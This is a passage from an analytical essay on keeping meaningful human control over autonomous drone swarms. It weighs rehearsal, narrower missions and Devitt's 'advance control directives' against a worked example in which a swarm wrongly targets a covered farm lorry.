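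At a quarter of normal speed, the example mission would take two hours and 40 minutes, giving the commander 160 seconds for each nomination. The commander could close the northern half of the district and see whether the drones go home or crowd into the south. After a few runs, the commander would have a reasonable idea of what the real order would do.

Rehearsal mainly requires the commander's time and a good simulator, and staff have to repeat the work whenever engineers update the software. A simulator also contains only what its designers thought to include. If all its farm lorries are uncovered, the commander can rehearse for a month without learning how the system handles one covered by a tarpaulin. Devitt offers no experiment comparing commanders who rehearsed in this way with others who didn't.

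### Narrower missions

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* argues that controlling the context in which a weapon operates makes its effects more predictable. The Geneva text also calls for limits on area and duration. Such limits can also give the commander more time for each target.

Suppose the commander divides the district into three and sends the swarm over one part at a time, for 40 minutes each. With 20 nominations per mission, the commander would have two minutes for each, enough for a thorough check. The classifier would still be wrong about two vehicles per mission on average, but the commander would have a realistic chance of catching those errors.

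Searching the whole district would now take two hours. Three commanders could do it in 40 minutes, but the army would need more staff. Keeping the swarm away from civilian vehicles altogether, as the Red Cross proposes, would need fewer people but rule out missions like this one.

### Instructions fixed in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, asks whether a commander can make the important decisions before launch and stay responsible for them while out of contact. She models her "advance control directive" on the advance care directive, in which patients specify which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide.

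The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. They would work through scenarios and record what the system may and may not do in each. The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it covers and the commander's attitude to risk. It would also divide responsibility between manufacturer and commander, and specify what records the system must keep. During the mission, the system would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive. It would give the commander its records once contact resumed.

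This addresses the lack of time during an attack and the commander's ignorance of what others in the chain already know. An engineer who knows about tarpaulins would have to tell the commander before the commander signs. Devitt compares this to informed consent in medicine. In her view, a commander who gets only part of the relevant information cannot be morally responsible for the decision.

A directive can only use conditions that the swarm can detect. "Do not attack farm lorries" would not have saved the lorry, but "Do not attack parked vehicles in rain without human approval" would have. A limit on the number of nominations might work even if nobody had foreseen the problem with tarpaulins. The example mission normally produces about 15 nominations every ten minutes, but on the wet day it would produce 28 or 29. A swarm ordered to stop and wait after 25 nominations in ten minutes would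 rarely stop on a normal day, if nominations did not bunch together, and would probably stop on the wet one. Before stopping, it would have attacked some farm vehicles, but far fewer than 60.

Devitt reports some successes with advance care directives, for example among dementia patients, but also "a wealth of evidence" that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and conversations held beforehand rarely cover what happens. War is at least as hard to predict. She mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

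She answers that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind, and that commanders can restrict it to a few functions they have planned for. But a fixed response can be dangerous when the situation has changed. She has not tested her proposed method on a weapon, and she does not endorse any particular use of autonomous weapons. She claims that if a use is justified, a directive should set out why.

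The work before launch would be considerable. The commander who signs needs to know the system in detail, and Devitt thinks senior officers should understand the directive for every system under their command. If they read only a short summary, they are again relying on an account they may have no time to check.

### Whether a slower force loses

Most of these remedies slow the swarm down or need more people, and an enemy may not accept either drawback. Devitt notes that defence companies promote faster attacks as a way around the limits of human thinking. She accepts that practice can speed up instinctive decisions but not careful deliberation. She proposes deliberating before the mission, so that the weapon can still act quickly during it.

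The delay also doesn't have to apply to every target. Suppose 30 of the 54 real targets are parked, and the swarm waits two minutes for a second look before attacking anything parked. If one in ten of the parked targets drives away in that time, the swarm loses three targets, about 6% of the 54. It can attack moving vehicles as quickly as before, and a missile-defence system would not wait at all. The second look would save the lorry if it came from an independent source or if someone recognised the lorry in the footage.

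An enemy that learned of the two-minute rule could move its trucks every 90 seconds, which would make the loss much larger. But drivers who keep moving have less time to hide, unload or fire. No published trial seems to have compared a swarm that waits with one that doesn't, so it is unclear which side would gain more.
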